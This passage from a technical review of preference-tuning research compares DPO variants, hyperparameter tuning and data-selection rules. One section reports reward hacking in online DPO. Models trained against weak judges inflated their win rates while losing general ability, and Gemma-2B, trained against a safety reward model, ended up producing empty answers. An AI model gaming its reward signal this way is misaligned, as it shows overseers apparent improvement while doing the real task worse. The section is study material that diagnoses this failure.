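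The noise may be more or less than 1.5 points, depending on the experiment. For the 8-billion-parameter models that Gorbatovski and colleagues trained, the limited number of prompts alone gives standard errors of about 1.2 points in the raw win rate and 0.8 in the length-controlled one, and differences between training runs add to that. But the errors are partly shared, because all the models answer the same prompts and similar settings tend to produce similar models. If half the variance is common to every run, the inflation from picking the best of 20 tries falls from 2.8 points to 2.0.

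Settings also differ in real quality, so the best score reflects more than luck. If true scores vary between settings with a standard deviation of 2 points, and the noise is still 1.5, the best of 20 will score about 4.7 points above the average. Around 3.0 of those points are real and 1.7 are noise. A researcher can separate the two by retraining the chosen version with a new seed and scoring it on prompts that weren't used to choose it.

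### Eight losses on one pipeline

The most direct test of the sceptics' argument is to tune every method and see which gains remain. Gorbatovski and colleagues did this for DPO and seven other losses. They fine-tuned Llama-3.2-3B, Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B on UltraChat, then trained each SFT model on UltraFeedback with each loss. The project took about 651 GPU-days.

They searched at least six values of β per loss, usually with four learning rates between 3 × 10⁻⁷ and 10⁻⁶. The search was not perfectly equal. They skipped the lowest learning rate for DPO and a loss called IPO on the Llama models, because performance had been falling as the rate went down. They used a single learning rate for SimPO on the 8-billion-parameter model. The second column of the table below gives the number of combinations in each grid.

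| Loss, Llama-3.1-8B | Settings searched | AlpacaEval 2, length-controlled (standard error) | AlpacaEval 2, raw (standard error) | Arena-Hard (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 18 | 26.8% (0.8) | 23.7% (1.3) | 19.0% (17.1–20.8) |
| IPO | 18 | 28.2% (0.8) | 24.4% (1.3) | 19.1% (17.5–20.6) |
| SimPO | 7 | 27.7% (0.8) | 25.6% (1.3) | 21.5% (19.6–23.4) |
| ORPO | 24 | 28.3% (0.7) | 28.6% (1.3) | 20.9% (18.9–22.9) |
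| APO-Zero | 28 | 23.2% (0.8) | 19.0% (1.2) | 17.3% (15.5–19.1) |
| NCA | 36 | 23.2% (0.8) | 18.7% (1.2) | 15.1% (13.6–16.7) |
| Cal-DPO | 24 | 23.2% (0.8) | 18.9% (1.2) | 15.2% (13.7–16.8) |
| ASFT | 24 | 20.8% (0.8) | 16.3% (1.1) | 13.5% (11.9–15.0) |

The SFT model scored 10.3% on the length-controlled measure, and even the weakest loss doubled that score. ORPO came first, 1.4 points above DPO. If the two scores are treated as independent, the 95% interval for that lead is about −0.6 to 3.5 points. The intervals for IPO and SimPO also include zero, and the interval for SimPO's 2.5-point lead on Arena-Hard barely includes it.

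Gorbatovski and colleagues conclude that after tuning, every method does about as well as DPO or worse. That is a little too strong, because ORPO leads DPO by 4.9 points in raw win rate, with an interval of roughly 1.3 to 8.5. Much of that lead may come from longer answers, since it shrinks considerably under length control.

ORPO's lead also depends on one training run. Each score in the table is the best from a grid of settings, each trained once. To check for lucky settings, the team averaged the top three length-controlled scores for each loss. By that average, ORPO trailed DPO, 25.7% to 26.2%. ORPO's best setting scored 28.3%, but its next two averaged only 24.4%. IPO and SimPO still led DPO on this measure, by 0.9 and 0.8 points.

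DPO may still be slightly undertuned here. Both DPO and IPO did best at 10⁻⁶, the highest learning rate in the grid, so their best rates may be higher. Mahadik and colleagues' best UltraFeedback settings for DPO, on Qwen3 models, used four times that rate.

The eight losses were even closer together on the smaller Llama model, scoring between 10.3% and 11.4% on the length-controlled measure, with standard errors of about half a point. DPO scored highest. On an easier task, summarising Reddit posts, seven of the eight won 90% to 93% of comparisons with reference summaries, which leaves little room for any loss to stand out.

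These scores all depend on a language-model judge, so the team also trained Qwen2.5 models on mathematics and checked their final answers. Averaged over six test sets, DPO had the highest accuracy at both model sizes, 30.2% with 7 billion parameters and 32.8% with 14 billion. ORPO came within 0.01 points of DPO at the larger size. This is probably the best evidence for those who doubt that changing the loss helps, because neither a judge's preferences nor answer length could have hidden a benefit from the change.

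### The difference that tuning did not remove

Four of the methods in the table, DPO, IPO, SimPO and ORPO, use pairwise losses, which depend only on the difference between the scores of the chosen and rejected answers. The other four use pointwise losses, which have terms that push each answer's score separately. On the 8-billion-parameter model, the pairwise group averaged 5.1 points higher on the length-controlled measure.

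Unequal tuning can't explain this gap, because the pointwise losses were tuned over more settings. NCA, a pointwise loss, had 36 settings and SimPO, a pairwise one, had seven, yet SimPO finished 4.4 points ahead. The gap doesn't come from one lucky run per method either, since the lowest top-three average in the pairwise group (25.7%) is above the highest in the pointwise group (22.8%).

Gorbatovski and colleagues also compared the real grouping of the eight losses with every other way of splitting them into two groups of four. Of the 70 possible splits, the real one produced the largest gap on all four measures they used for this model. If the grouping made no difference, the chance of that would be 1 in 70 for a single measure. But all four measures scored the same trained models, so they aren't four independent confirmations. At 3 billion parameters, the length-controlled gap was only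 0.5 points, and there was practically no gap on MT-Bench.

The worked example from earlier shows how the two types differ. If both log ratios, 2 and −8, drop by 5, the DPO loss stays the same. A simple pointwise loss is

$$-\log\sigma(\beta\Delta_w)-\log\sigma(-\beta\Delta_l)$$

which, with β = 0.1, rises from 0.97 to 1.10. It therefore pushes the model to correct the overall level of the scores for that prompt, even though the order of the answers hasn't changed.

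The team's explanation is that this correction takes up some of a model's capacity, leaving less for pairs it still ranks wrongly. A large enough model can do both, and a very small one will struggle with the hard pairs under either loss, so the gap should be widest at intermediate sizes. The team tested this in a toy setup with small neural networks and 1,000 random seeds per configuration. All the losses ranked answers equally well when there were no differences in level between prompts. When the team added such differences, the pairwise losses did better in intermediate-sized networks but not in larger ones.

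A cleaner test on the mathematics problems changed only whether the score entered the loss in pairwise or pointwise form. Using the scoring formula from a method called AlphaPO, the 14-billion-parameter model got 31.6% with the pairwise form and 29.2% with the pointwise form. Using a second formula, it got 28.4% and 27.5%, respectively.

So the choice of loss can matter by several points, and careful tuning makes the difference easier to see. But DPO is already pairwise, so this finding is no reason to expect another pairwise loss to beat it.

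### A tweak can make tuning easier

Comparing only the best settings also hides information that would be useful to people who can't run a large search. Ahrabian and colleagues studied this in 2024, with models that are now old. They trained Phi-3 Medium on a safety dataset using DPO, SimPO and length-normalised DPO, tested it on prompts from a different dataset, and scored the answers with a reward model.

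At their best settings, the three methods performed almost equally well. SimPO's mean score was 2.7% higher than DPO's, and the length-normalised version's was 0.3% higher. In a direct comparison, SimPO's answer scored higher on 51.1% of prompts and DPO's on 47.5%. Part of this small lead may come from picking the best result, since the grid had 24 combinations of SimPO's own settings and only five values of β for DPO.

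The methods' results diverged when tuning was imperfect. Ahrabian and colleagues compared the methods again, using the version of each that ranked at the 75th percentile of its tuning grid, and DPO's answers beat SimPO's on only 44.3% of prompts. They describe a sharp drop for DPO but not for the other two methods, and report that many DPO runs failed to improve on the SFT model at all.

Suppose one in ten DPO settings scores close to the peak, and one in three does for a tweaked loss. With five random tries, a developer has a 41% chance of finding a good setting for DPO and an 87% chance for the tweak. The tweak is worth having even though both methods have the same peak score. A paper could fairly report this as a gain in ease of tuning, but it would need to show results across the whole grid of settings.

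It is still unclear which methods are easier to tune. Gorbatovski and colleagues found that losses with a reference model were generally more stable and less likely to degrade, which would favour DPO over SimPO and ORPO. Their data, models and scoring differed from those in the 2024 experiment, so either result may be specific to its set-up.

### From losses to data selection and schedules

Most of this evidence concerns the loss, and there is a mathematical reason why tuned losses end up close together. A pairwise loss of the form $f(\beta\rho)$, where $\rho$ is the gap between the two log ratios, has the gradient

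$$\beta f'(\beta\rho)\,\nabla\rho$$

When $\beta\rho$ is small, $f'(\beta\rho)$ is nearly the same for every pair, so all such losses update the model in nearly the same direction, and adjusting the learning rate can make up for the difference in step size. At β = 0.003, the best value for DPO on Llama-3.1-8B, raising the gap $\rho$ from 0 to 10 changes the factor on a pair's update only from 0.50 to 0.49. The losses do differ once gaps reach the hundreds, and the argument doesn't cover SimPO or ORPO, which change $\rho$ itself.

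Data selection is different because it changes which pairs contribute a $\nabla\rho$. No choice of β or learning rate can reproduce the effect of removing half the dataset, or of Wang and colleagues' shift from raising chosen answers to lowering rejected ones. The near-tie among tuned pairwise losses is therefore weak evidence that selection and scheduling don't work.

The rest of the sceptics' argument applies more easily to selection methods, which add choices of their own, such as how many pairs to keep and which model scores them. Trying five fractions of the data at each of four learning rates already takes 20 runs.

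Identical settings may also favour one recipe, because the two training runs differ in length. With 128 pairs per update, one pass through 60,000 pairs takes about 469 updates, while two passes through a selected 6,000 pairs take about 94.

Unequal tuning and picking the best result do not easily explain two results from the previous section. The tuning behind Gao and colleagues' curves favoured plain DPO, and Wang and colleagues found gains from schedules they had not selected. But neither result shows that the particular choice of pairs or schedule was responsible. For pair selection, the closest equivalent of a shared tuning grid would be a random subset of the same size, trained for the same number of updates and given its own search over β and the learning rate.

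## The case that the gains are real but confined to one model size and dataset

A small change to a preference-tuning recipe can help in the experiment that introduced it and fail to help in a later one without either team making a mistake. The two experiments usually differ in model size, model family or preference data, and the benefit may depend on any of these. On this view, the original gain is real, and the only error is to expect the same gain with other models or data.

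### SimPO moves from last place to first

The best-known recent evidence for this view comes from Li, who put 51 training algorithms into one codebase so that comparable runs would differ only in the loss. The main comparison covers eight of them on Qwen 2.5 Instruct models with 0.5 to 7 billion parameters. Three use online reinforcement learning, and Li ran those only on the two smallest models. The other five are SFT and four preference methods: DPO, IPO, SimPO and KTO, which learns from single answers marked good or bad.

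The preference pairs came from models' own attempts at the 7,473 training problems in GSM8K, while SFT used the reference solutions. Li then scored the models on 1,319 test problems. The strict rule gives credit only for a correct answer in the required format, while the lenient rule also accepts other formats.

| Training | 0.5B, strict | 1.5B, strict | 3B, strict | 7B, strict | 7B, lenient |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
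| None (starting model) | 19.6% | 31.2% | 10.7% | 75.8% | – |
| SFT | 34.0% | 54.4% | 18.4% | 76.4% | 80.3% |
| DPO | 34.0% | 49.1% | 14.4% | 83.9% | 85.0% |
| IPO | 34.5% | 52.2% | – | 81.4% | 83.1% |
| KTO | 33.8% | 51.2% | 15.3% | 80.2% | 82.5% |
| SimPO | 26.1% | 38.7% | 6.9% | 85.8% | 81.0% |

Under the strict rule, SimPO trails DPO by 10.4 points at 1.5 billion parameters but leads it by 2.0 points at 7 billion. A researcher who tested only one size might therefore have dismissed or recommended SimPO depending on which size they chose.

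SimPO's deficit at 1.5 billion parameters is much better established than its lead at 7 billion. At the smaller size, Li used three working seeds, and the gap is several times the variation between them. The 7-billion runs lacked the fix for the seed fault, so each score effectively comes from a single run. If the two scores are treated as independent, the 95% interval for SimPO's lead is about −0.8 to 4.7 points, accounting only for the limited number of test problems. SimPO clearly caught up with DPO but may not have overtaken it.

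SimPO's settings may also have hurt its results on the small models. Li used β = 0.1 and a target margin of 0.5 at every size. SimPO multiplies the difference in log-probability per token by β, so a pair meets the target only when that difference reaches 5. At that point, the chosen answer's tokens are on average about 150 times as probable as the rejected one's. Few pairs are likely to reach this target, so the loss keeps pushing hard on almost all of them.

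### Low-rank training and answer format

The training method changed between the columns along with model size. Li updated all the weights in models of up to 3 billion parameters, but trained the 7-billion model with LoRA (low-rank adaptation), which freezes the original weights and trains small matrices added to them. LoRA limits how much training can change a model, so it might have protected the largest model from damage that SimPO does when all the weights are updated.

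To separate the effect of model size from that of LoRA, Li also trained the 3-billion-parameter model with LoRA. SFT scored 18.0% with LoRA and 18.4% without it, DPO scored 16.0% and 14.4%, and SimPO scored 6.9% both ways. When both model sizes are trained with LoRA, SimPO is 9.1 points behind DPO at 3 billion parameters and 2.0 points ahead at the other size, so the switch to LoRA can't fully explain the reversal.

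But Li did not have the hardware to train the 7-billion-parameter model without LoRA. LoRA could matter little at 3 billion parameters and a lot at 7 billion, in which case the reversal would appear only when the larger model is trained with LoRA. The 3-billion-parameter model is also poorly suited to detecting an effect. Before any training, it scored 62.9% under the lenient rule and 10.7% under the strict one, so its strict scores mostly measure formatting.

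Formatting matters at 7 billion parameters too. Under the lenient rule, SimPO drops to last among the four preference methods, 4.0 points behind DPO. It was also last at 1.5 billion, 6.8 points behind. The reversal between SimPO and DPO therefore disappears when the same answers are graded leniently. A strict score can exceed a lenient one when a model writes more numbers after its marked answer and the lenient rule picks up the wrong one. Li accepts that format contributes to the reversal. The lenient scores suggest that format accounts for nearly all of SimPO's rise above DPO, and that SimPO taught the larger model to present its answers well but did not improve its mathematics more than DPO did.

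One reversal remains under lenient marking, where SFT beats DPO by 5.8 points at 1.5 billion parameters but trails it by 4.7 points at 7 billion. This is fairly good evidence that model size can change which kind of training works best, but switching between SFT and DPO is a much larger change than a tweak to a preference-tuning recipe.

*Asking for What Was Never Requested* (2026), a study of agents that ask questions, reports no ranking by model size because the order differed between two test sets for the same trained models, and a genuine size effect should not change sign in that way. This check is useful but a little too strict, since a real effect can be specific to one task. But SimPO's lead fails even a milder version, in which the problems stay the same and only the marking rule changes.

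### Settings chosen for another size or dataset

Li kept each method's settings the same at every model size, which would be harmless if settings that work well at one size also worked well at the others. Mahadik and colleagues tested whether this was true for plain DPO, using the nine combinations of β and learning rate they had tried on all five Qwen3 models.

The nine settings were ranked for each model size by average performance on the four chat benchmarks. The rankings for the 0.6- and 1.7-billion-parameter models had a rank correlation of 0.70, and those for the 4-, 8- and 14-billion-parameter models had correlations of 0.48 to 0.82 with one another. All six correlations between the two groups were negative, from −0.13 to −0.72, so settings that did well on a small model tended to do badly on a large one.

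With only nine settings, a correlation has to reach about 0.7 in either direction to be unlikely to arise by chance, and most of these don't. The two judges also ranked the settings differently at 0.6 billion parameters, where their correlation was −0.27. But they agreed closely at every larger size, so noise in the judging is a poor explanation for the reversal between 1.7 and 4 billion.

Rank correlations don't measure the cost of using the wrong setting, so Mahadik and colleagues also calculated transfer regret. They take the best setting for one model or dataset, use it on another, and compute

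$$\text{regret}=\frac{Z_{\text{best}}-Z_{\text{transferred}}}{Z_{\text{best}}-Z_{\text{worst}}}$$

where $Z$ is a setting's average score after rescaling each benchmark to a common spread. If the scores on the new model run from −1.2 to 0.8 and the transferred setting gets 0.3, its regret is 0.25. As before, 0 is the best of the nine settings and 1 the worst.

Across all eleven benchmarks, the best setting for the 1.7-billion-parameter model had a regret of 0.997 on the 4-billion model. The best setting for the 0.6-billion model did much better on the 8-billion model, with a regret of 0.287, despite the larger difference in size. Rankings also differed between two models of similar size from different families, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B, with a correlation of −0.40.

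Mahadik and colleagues then repeated the nine runs at each size with UltraFeedback in place of Dolci-Instruct-DPO. They kept the same SFT models and benchmarks.

| Qwen3 size | Best on Dolci (learning rate, β) | Best on UltraFeedback (learning rate, β) | Regret, Dolci to UltraFeedback | Regret, UltraFeedback to Dolci |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6B | 4 × 10⁻⁶, 0.01 | 4 × 10⁻⁶, 0.01 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
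| 1.7B | 4 × 10⁻⁶, 0.01 | 4 × 10⁻⁶, 0.04 | 0.25 | 0.11 |
| 4B | 2 × 10⁻⁶, 0.01 | 4 × 10⁻⁶, 0.04 | 0.67 | 0.92 |
| 8B | 1 × 10⁻⁶, 0.01 | 4 × 10⁻⁶, 0.04 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 14B | 1 × 10⁻⁶, 0.01 | 4 × 10⁻⁶, 0.04 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

For the two largest models, the best setting on each dataset was the worst of the nine on the other. This result comes from one pair of datasets and one training seed. Many of the best settings were also at the edge of the grid, so better ones may exist outside it. Regret is measured relative to the gap between the best and worst settings, so a regret of 1 can be a large or small loss.

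The cause may be the amount of training rather than the content of the pairs. One pass through Dolci takes about 2,031 updates, against 469 for UltraFeedback. At 8 and 14 billion parameters, the best learning rate multiplied by the number of updates is 0.0020 on Dolci and 0.0019 on UltraFeedback. The best total movement may therefore be about the same on both datasets, which would require larger steps in the shorter run. This can't fully explain the regret, because the best β differs too, but runs of equal length would show how much of it remains.

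These experiments did not test a tweak, so they support the third view only indirectly. When a team applies a tweak to a new model with the same settings, the gain may disappear because those settings don't suit the new model. If the gain returns after the team retunes both recipes, it was never confined to the first model, but if it is still missing after equal tuning, the case that it was confined is much stronger.

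*Direct Preference Optimization with Rating Information* (2026) comes closer to that test. Its experiments on SmolLM2 models used retuned baselines, because the best settings for models with 7 or 8 billion parameters did not suit small ones. The ranking of the methods still changed with model size. Two variants, RPO and RIPO, were best at 135 million parameters. A third, RDPO, matched them at 360 million and was clearly ahead at 1.7 billion. A fourth, ML-RDPO, beat plain DPO at all three sizes, as a theorem in the paper had predicted. A tweak can therefore keep its gain over the plain baseline across sizes even if the ranking among tweaks changes. The comparison used each method's best epoch, picked by its win rate against the reference model, so some of the changes in ranking may be selection noise.

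### What would make the view a prediction

Anyone could explain away a failed replication by claiming that the original gain was confined to one model size and dataset, because the two setups always differ in some way.

Saying that a gain is confined to one model is a stronger statistical claim than people tend to notice, because it requires an interval for the difference between gains that excludes zero. Suppose a tweak gains 3 points on one model and 1 point on another, each with a 95% interval of plus or minus 2. Only the first interval excludes zero, so a reader may conclude that the tweak works only on the first model. But the difference between the gains is 2 points, with an interval of plus or minus 2.8, so the results are compatible with the same gain on both.

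This view becomes testable if researchers name a condition they can measure before training, fix the cut-off in advance, and say where the tweak should fail as well as where it should work. They then need to try the tweak on models and datasets they didn't use to choose the condition. Model size alone is a weak candidate for that condition, because in Mahadik and colleagues' results it didn't predict regret even within one model family.

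### Conditions that researchers have proposed

The best source of answers for preference pairs can differ between models. In *Is On-Policy Data always the Best Choice*, Sun, Li and colleagues (2025) compared training on UltraFeedback's existing answers with training on the model's own answers. Llama-3-8B-Instruct's length-controlled win rate on AlpacaEval 2 rose 9.5 points with its own answers and 3.1 with the existing ones. Zephyr-7B gained more from the existing answers, at 12.7 points compared with 5.6 from its own.

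After a first round on existing answers, Zephyr gained 12.5 points from a second round on its own answers and only 3.0 from another round on the existing ones. The model's size and family hadn't changed, so neither can explain the switch in which answers helped more. Sun and colleagues think a model first needs varied answers to learn what people prefer, and later high-quality ones to refine what it has learned.

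To tell the two stages apart, the paper uses a separate preference model, PairRM, to compare the model's own answers with the existing answers to the same prompts. The boundary score is the share of comparisons that the model's own answers win. (A caption in the paper inverts this ratio, but the algorithm and the scores fit only the definition given here.) The existing answers should help more when the score is below 0.5, and the model's own answers should help more when it is above 0.5. Zephyr scored 0.40 at the start and 0.66 after one round of training on existing answers.

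The rule was right for eight of nine starting points across Llama-3, Zephyr and Phi-2. Sun and colleagues had already seen those training results when they proposed the two stages, so the six additional starting points from Qwen2.5-1.5B and Pythia-6.9B are a fairer test. The rule was right for all six, but it recommended using the existing answers every time, and for Pythia the two options differed by less than 0.6 points.

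A simpler rule, based only on the starting model's length-controlled win rate, would have done slightly better than the boundary score. The existing answers helped more in all eleven cases where that win rate was below 14%, and the model's own answers helped more in all four where it was above 20%. The comparison isn't fair, because the cut-off was chosen after seeing the results, but it suggests that the boundary score may mostly measure how good the model already is.

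Pan and colleagues propose the quality of the chosen answers as the condition. Their argument starts from the model that minimises the DPO loss:

$$\pi_{\text{DPO}}(y\mid x)\propto\left(\frac{\pi_w(y\mid x)}{\pi_l(y\mid x)}\right)^{1/\beta}\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)$$

The chosen answers come from the distribution $\pi_w$ and the rejected answers from $\pi_l$. Training raises the probability of answers that are more common among the chosen than among the rejected. If the chosen set lacks excellent answers, making the rejected answers worse will not add them.

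The test used an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, with three seeds per result. When the gap in quality between the two answers was held roughly constant, better chosen answers raised the length-controlled win rate by 7.1 to 8.7 points. When the chosen answers were fixed, a wider gap added only 0.8 to 1.4 points. Methods that keep large-margin pairs should therefore help a good deal where the filter also improves the chosen answers, and very little where it doesn't. *Small-Margin Preferences Still Matter* reports that 5,000 pairs with large rating gaps gave better AlpacaEval scores than 5,000 with small gaps, but that experiment did not hold the quality of the chosen answers fixed, so the improvement could have come from either the wider gaps or better chosen answers.

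The quality of the chosen answers also affected how much a change in the source of the data helped. When Pan and colleagues replaced 10% of the data with pairs that used the model's own answers, the win rate rose by 4.9 points where the chosen answers were good and by 1.9 where they were poor. Differences like this would support the third view, although this one comes from a single model.

Huang and Goyal (2025), in *DCRM*, try to predict the size of a gain using only the preference pairs. Their score divides a measure of how much better the chosen answer is by one of how much the two answers differ, in wording and in probability under the starting model. A high score means most of the difference between the answers is worth learning. Across many training sets, the average score correlated at 0.59 with the later gain on AlpacaEval, so it accounts for about a third of the variation in gains.

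The score is useful for screening datasets but too weak to predict whether a particular tweak will work. For Llama-3.2-1B, pairs built from the model's own answers scored more than twice as high as pairs built from Gemma-2-9B's answers, yet the Gemma pairs produced the better model, 24.6% to 22.8%. For Llama-2-7B, pairs built from the model's own answers produced a much better model, 22.4% to 15.9%.

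It is less clear whether individual preference pairs are good for one model and bad for another, though Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025) argue in *Towards Understanding Valuable Preference Data for Large Language Model Alignment* that they are. They estimate a pair's value as the dot product of its gradient and the average gradient on held-out pairs. In tests on two small models, pairs with middling values gave the most reliable improvement, while pairs with low values raised the held-out loss. The gradients depend on the model, so pairs selected for one model may not suit another.

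Gao and colleagues found more agreement between models. Four models with 2 to 9 billion parameters learned to rank 300 test pairs correctly in much the same sequence, even with different training data and seeds. The two findings can both hold if models largely agree on which pairs are harder but differ in how hard a pair they can usefully learn from. That fits Gao and colleagues' finding that larger models do best with a larger share of the pairs.

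This explanation could be tested with a forecast. A straight line through the best shares for the 3- and 14-billion-parameter models (64% and 81%), with model size on a logarithmic scale, predicts a best share of about 90% for a 32-billion-parameter model from the same family on the same data. A best share of 60% would count heavily against the explanation. But Gao and colleagues suggest tuning the share with an evaluator such as AlpacaEval 2, which fits the cut-off to the result it was supposed to predict.

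## Does choosing or ordering the data beat random choice?

Training a model in the same way on a random subset the size of the filtered one shows how much of a filter's gain comes from its choice of pairs and how much from using fewer pairs. Suppose the full dataset gives a win rate of 30%, the filtered subset 34% and the random subset 33%. The filter gains 4 points over the full dataset, but only 1 of those points comes from choosing the pairs well.

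The equivalent test for a schedule is to train on the same pairs in shuffled order. Some curricula also split training into stages or replace the reference model partway through, so the shuffled run needs the same stages and replacements.

A single random subset may be unusually good or bad. Bernardelle and Demartini (2024), in *Optimizing LLMs with Direct Preferences*, pooled three public datasets and trained a Mistral-7B model on random subsets of 20% to 100% of the pairs, repeating the series with three seeds. In two series, the improvements on MT-Bench rose and fell together as the subsets grew, with a correlation of 0.94. The third series differed noticeably between 40% and 80%. Each seed changed the training run as well as the subset, and MT-Bench has only 80 prompts, so the choice of pairs may explain only part of the difference between series. Even so, a selection rule should have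 to beat the average of several random subsets.

### Active selection in online DPO

In online DPO, the model in training writes several answers to each prompt, a judge marks the better answer in some pairs, and the model trains on those pairs before writing more. Labels cost money, so researchers have tried to choose the most informative pairs to label, an approach called active preference learning. *Random Is Hard to Beat* (Oh, Lee and colleagues, 2026) compared one such method with random choice, using the same number of labels and 625 updates for each.

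The rule has two steps. It first looks for prompts on which the model is uncertain. The model writes $M$ answers to a prompt $x$, and the rule estimates the entropy as

$$H(x)\approx-\frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M}\log\pi_\theta\big(y^{(m)}\mid x\big)$$

This entropy is high when the model spreads its probability over many different answers. As written, it also grows with answer length, because the formula doesn't divide the log-probability by the number of tokens. The rule keeps the $N$ prompts with the highest entropy, then picks the $K$ pairs of answers with the largest implicit margin in either direction, $\beta\,|\Delta_1-\Delta_2|$, where $\Delta_1$ and $\Delta_2$ are the two answers' log ratios. In these pairs, training has already moved the model strongly towards one answer, so the DPO update is large if the judge prefers the other.

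Oh and colleagues trained Llama-3.2-3B, Qwen3-1.7B, Gemma-2B and Qwen2.5-7B for harmlessness, helpfulness or general instruction-following. The judges included a small reward model built on DeBERTa, the reward models Beaver-7B and Skywork-Reward-V2, and three sizes of GPT-5. Each experiment's win rate is how often its judge preferred the trained model to the SFT model. The team also measured general ability as the average change in accuracy on seven standard benchmarks.

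They reported 27 combinations of task, judge and model, each with three seeds. The table gives eight of them, with standard deviations between seeds.

| Task and judge | Model | Win rate, random | Win rate, active | Ability, random (points) | Ability, active (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmlessness, GPT-5-mini | Qwen3-1.7B | 85.1% ± 1.2 | 66.4% ± 1.0 | +0.48 ± 0.30 | +0.71 ± 0.17 |
| Harmlessness, Skywork | Qwen3-1.7B | 60.9% ± 3.2 | 61.5% ± 1.7 | +1.18 ± 0.14 | +0.29 ± 0.84 |
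| Harmlessness, DeBERTa | Qwen3-1.7B | 97.9% ± 1.3 | 96.7% ± 1.4 | −5.33 ± 1.50 | −2.07 ± 0.87 |
| Harmlessness, Beaver | Gemma-2B | 54.9% ± 19.9 | 75.9% ± 20.2 | −9.55 ± 15.90 | +0.06 ± 0.36 |
| Helpfulness, Skywork | Llama-3.2-3B | 92.5% ± 2.7 | 72.0% ± 1.9 | −1.56 ± 4.68 | −0.36 ± 0.23 |
| Instructions, GPT-5 | Qwen2.5-7B | 54.7% ± 0.1 | 49.0% ± 0.9 | +0.09 ± 0.10 | +0.05 ± 0.03 |
| Instructions, DeBERTa | Llama-3.2-3B | 80.7% ± 2.0 | 43.9% ± 34.1 | +1.11 ± 0.57 | −9.42 ± 18.90 |
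| Instructions, Skywork | Gemma-2B | 53.0% ± 3.1 | 56.0% ± 10.5 | −9.63 ± 17.11 | −9.40 ± 16.83 |

Random choice had the higher average win rate in 17 of the 27 combinations. Oh and colleagues conclude that active selection offers little or no benefit, which arguably overstates its value. With GPT-5 models as judges, random choice won all six comparisons, by 3.4 to 18.7 points. With the full GPT-5 as judge, the actively trained model did no better than the SFT model it started from.

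Their explanation is that the model's own answers already supply varied and relevant pairs, so selection can add little. That would explain a tie with random choice but not a loss to it. The rule may hurt by concentrating the labels on a narrow set of prompts, though the experiments did not test this.

Active selection was also slow. One cycle of collecting labels and updating the model took 181 seconds, about 20 times as long as the 9 seconds with random pairs. When people supply the labels, the extra computing time could be justified if it reduced the number of labels needed, but there was no sign that this selection rule did so.

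### How win rates rose while ability fell

With DeBERTa as the harmlessness judge, Qwen3-1.7B beat its SFT version in about 97% of comparisons under either method but lost accuracy on the general benchmarks. A weak judge rewards features that only roughly track quality. Online DPO makes answers with those features more likely, the updated model writes the next batch, and the judge again picks the answers that have the most of them. The final win rate uses the same judge, so this drift appears as improvement.

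Oh and colleagues recorded an extreme case with Gemma-2B and Beaver, a reward model built for safety. The average answer shrank from 206 characters to 97 after 100 updates, 59 after 200 and 4 after 300. By update 500, all 16 sampled answers were empty, and the win rate was above 70%. Beaver probably scored empty answers higher because they can't contain anything harmful.

The win rate does reveal some of these failures. For Llama-3.2-3B trained on random pairs with the DeBERTa judge, the harmlessness win rate averaged 73.7% across three runs, with a standard deviation of 38.7 points. A spread that wide implies that one run lost most of its comparisons.

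The best argument for active selection is that it sometimes prevented a large drop in general accuracy. On harmlessness with Beaver, Gemma-2B lost 9.55 ± 15.90 points of general accuracy under random choice and nothing under active selection. With DeBERTa, it lost 12.35 ± 14.08 points under random choice and 0.39 ± 0.84 under active selection. The Beaver figures would fit one run that lost about 28 points and two that hardly changed, so the large average loss mostly reflects an occasional severe drop.

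Active selection also failed badly in some cases. On instruction-following with DeBERTa, the Llama model collapsed under active selection rather than random choice, and with Skywork both methods did badly on two of the three models. Over all 27 combinations, average ability fell by more than 9 points in six under random choice and in three under active selection. If each of those averages reflects a single failed run, random choice failed in six of 81 runs and active selection in three of 81, a difference that could easily be chance.

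Oh and colleagues tested only one selection rule, on models of up to 7 billion parameters and two sources of prompts. A more serious limit is that they used online data. Most selection papers instead filter a fixed dataset, in which other models wrote the answers and some labels are wrong. A filter can remove pairs that are mislabelled, too hard or unlike anything the model would write, but online data contain few pairs of that last kind. The result is therefore weak evidence against BeeS or Selective DPO.

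### Choosing which two answers to compare

In *ActiveUltraFeedback*, Melikidze, Schneider and colleagues (2026) tested selection on answers from other models. They collected answers from 30 language models to each UltraFeedback prompt and tried nine rules for choosing which two to pair. Every rule used the same prompts and produced one pair per prompt, so dataset size could not explain the differences. They then trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on each dataset with DPO.

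Three of the rules came from earlier research on dueling bandits, the problem of finding good options through pairwise comparisons. InfoMax picks the pair whose outcome is most uncertain. Double Thompson sampling draws a plausible score for every answer and takes the highest, then repeats the draw to find a second answer. MaxMinLCB, which a co-author of the new paper helped develop, looks for an answer that should do well against every other answer. Melikidze and colleagues also proposed two rules, DRTS and DeltaUCB, which are designed to pair a strong answer with a weak one.

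| Rule | Quality of chosen answer (out of 5) | Quality of rejected answer | Average gain on four benchmarks (points) | Gain on AlpacaEval 2 (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random pair | 4.52 | 3.56 | 4.6 | 7.7 |
| Best of four random answers, with one of the others | 4.75 | 3.81 | 3.6 | 7.2 |
| InfoMax | 3.67 | 3.16 | 1.6 | 2.0 |
| Double Thompson sampling | 4.86 | 4.58 | 2.3 | 3.7 |
| MaxMinLCB | 4.86 | 4.68 | 1.6 | 2.7 |
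| Best and worst of all 30 | 4.93 | 1.61 | 11.1 | 28.9 |
| DeltaQwen (large and small Qwen3 model) | 4.55 | 2.92 | 13.7 | 31.6 |
| DRTS | 4.75 | 1.97 | 12.7 | 25.9 |
| DeltaUCB | 4.71 | 2.11 | 12.0 | 28.1 |

All three bandit rules did worse than random choice. Two of them found excellent answers but paired them with others nearly as good, which left DPO little to learn from. DeltaQwen, which always pairs an answer from the 32-billion-parameter Qwen3 model with one from the 0.6-billion version, beat random choice by 9 points. Another team had devised it, so this is independent evidence for selection. However, reward models trained on DeltaQwen's pairs improved by only 10.0 points on the benchmark RewardBench 2, compared with 27.8 for random pairs.

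The results are hard to reconcile with Pan and colleagues' view that the quality of the chosen answer matters most. DRTS and the best-of-four rule chose answers of the same quality, 4.75, but DRTS paired them with much worse answers and gained 9.1 points more. Pan and colleagues also cite earlier research in which pairing the best answer with the worst worked about as well as pairing it with a random one. They accept, however, that a pair needs sufficient contrast, so the two sets of findings may differ mainly in how much is enough.

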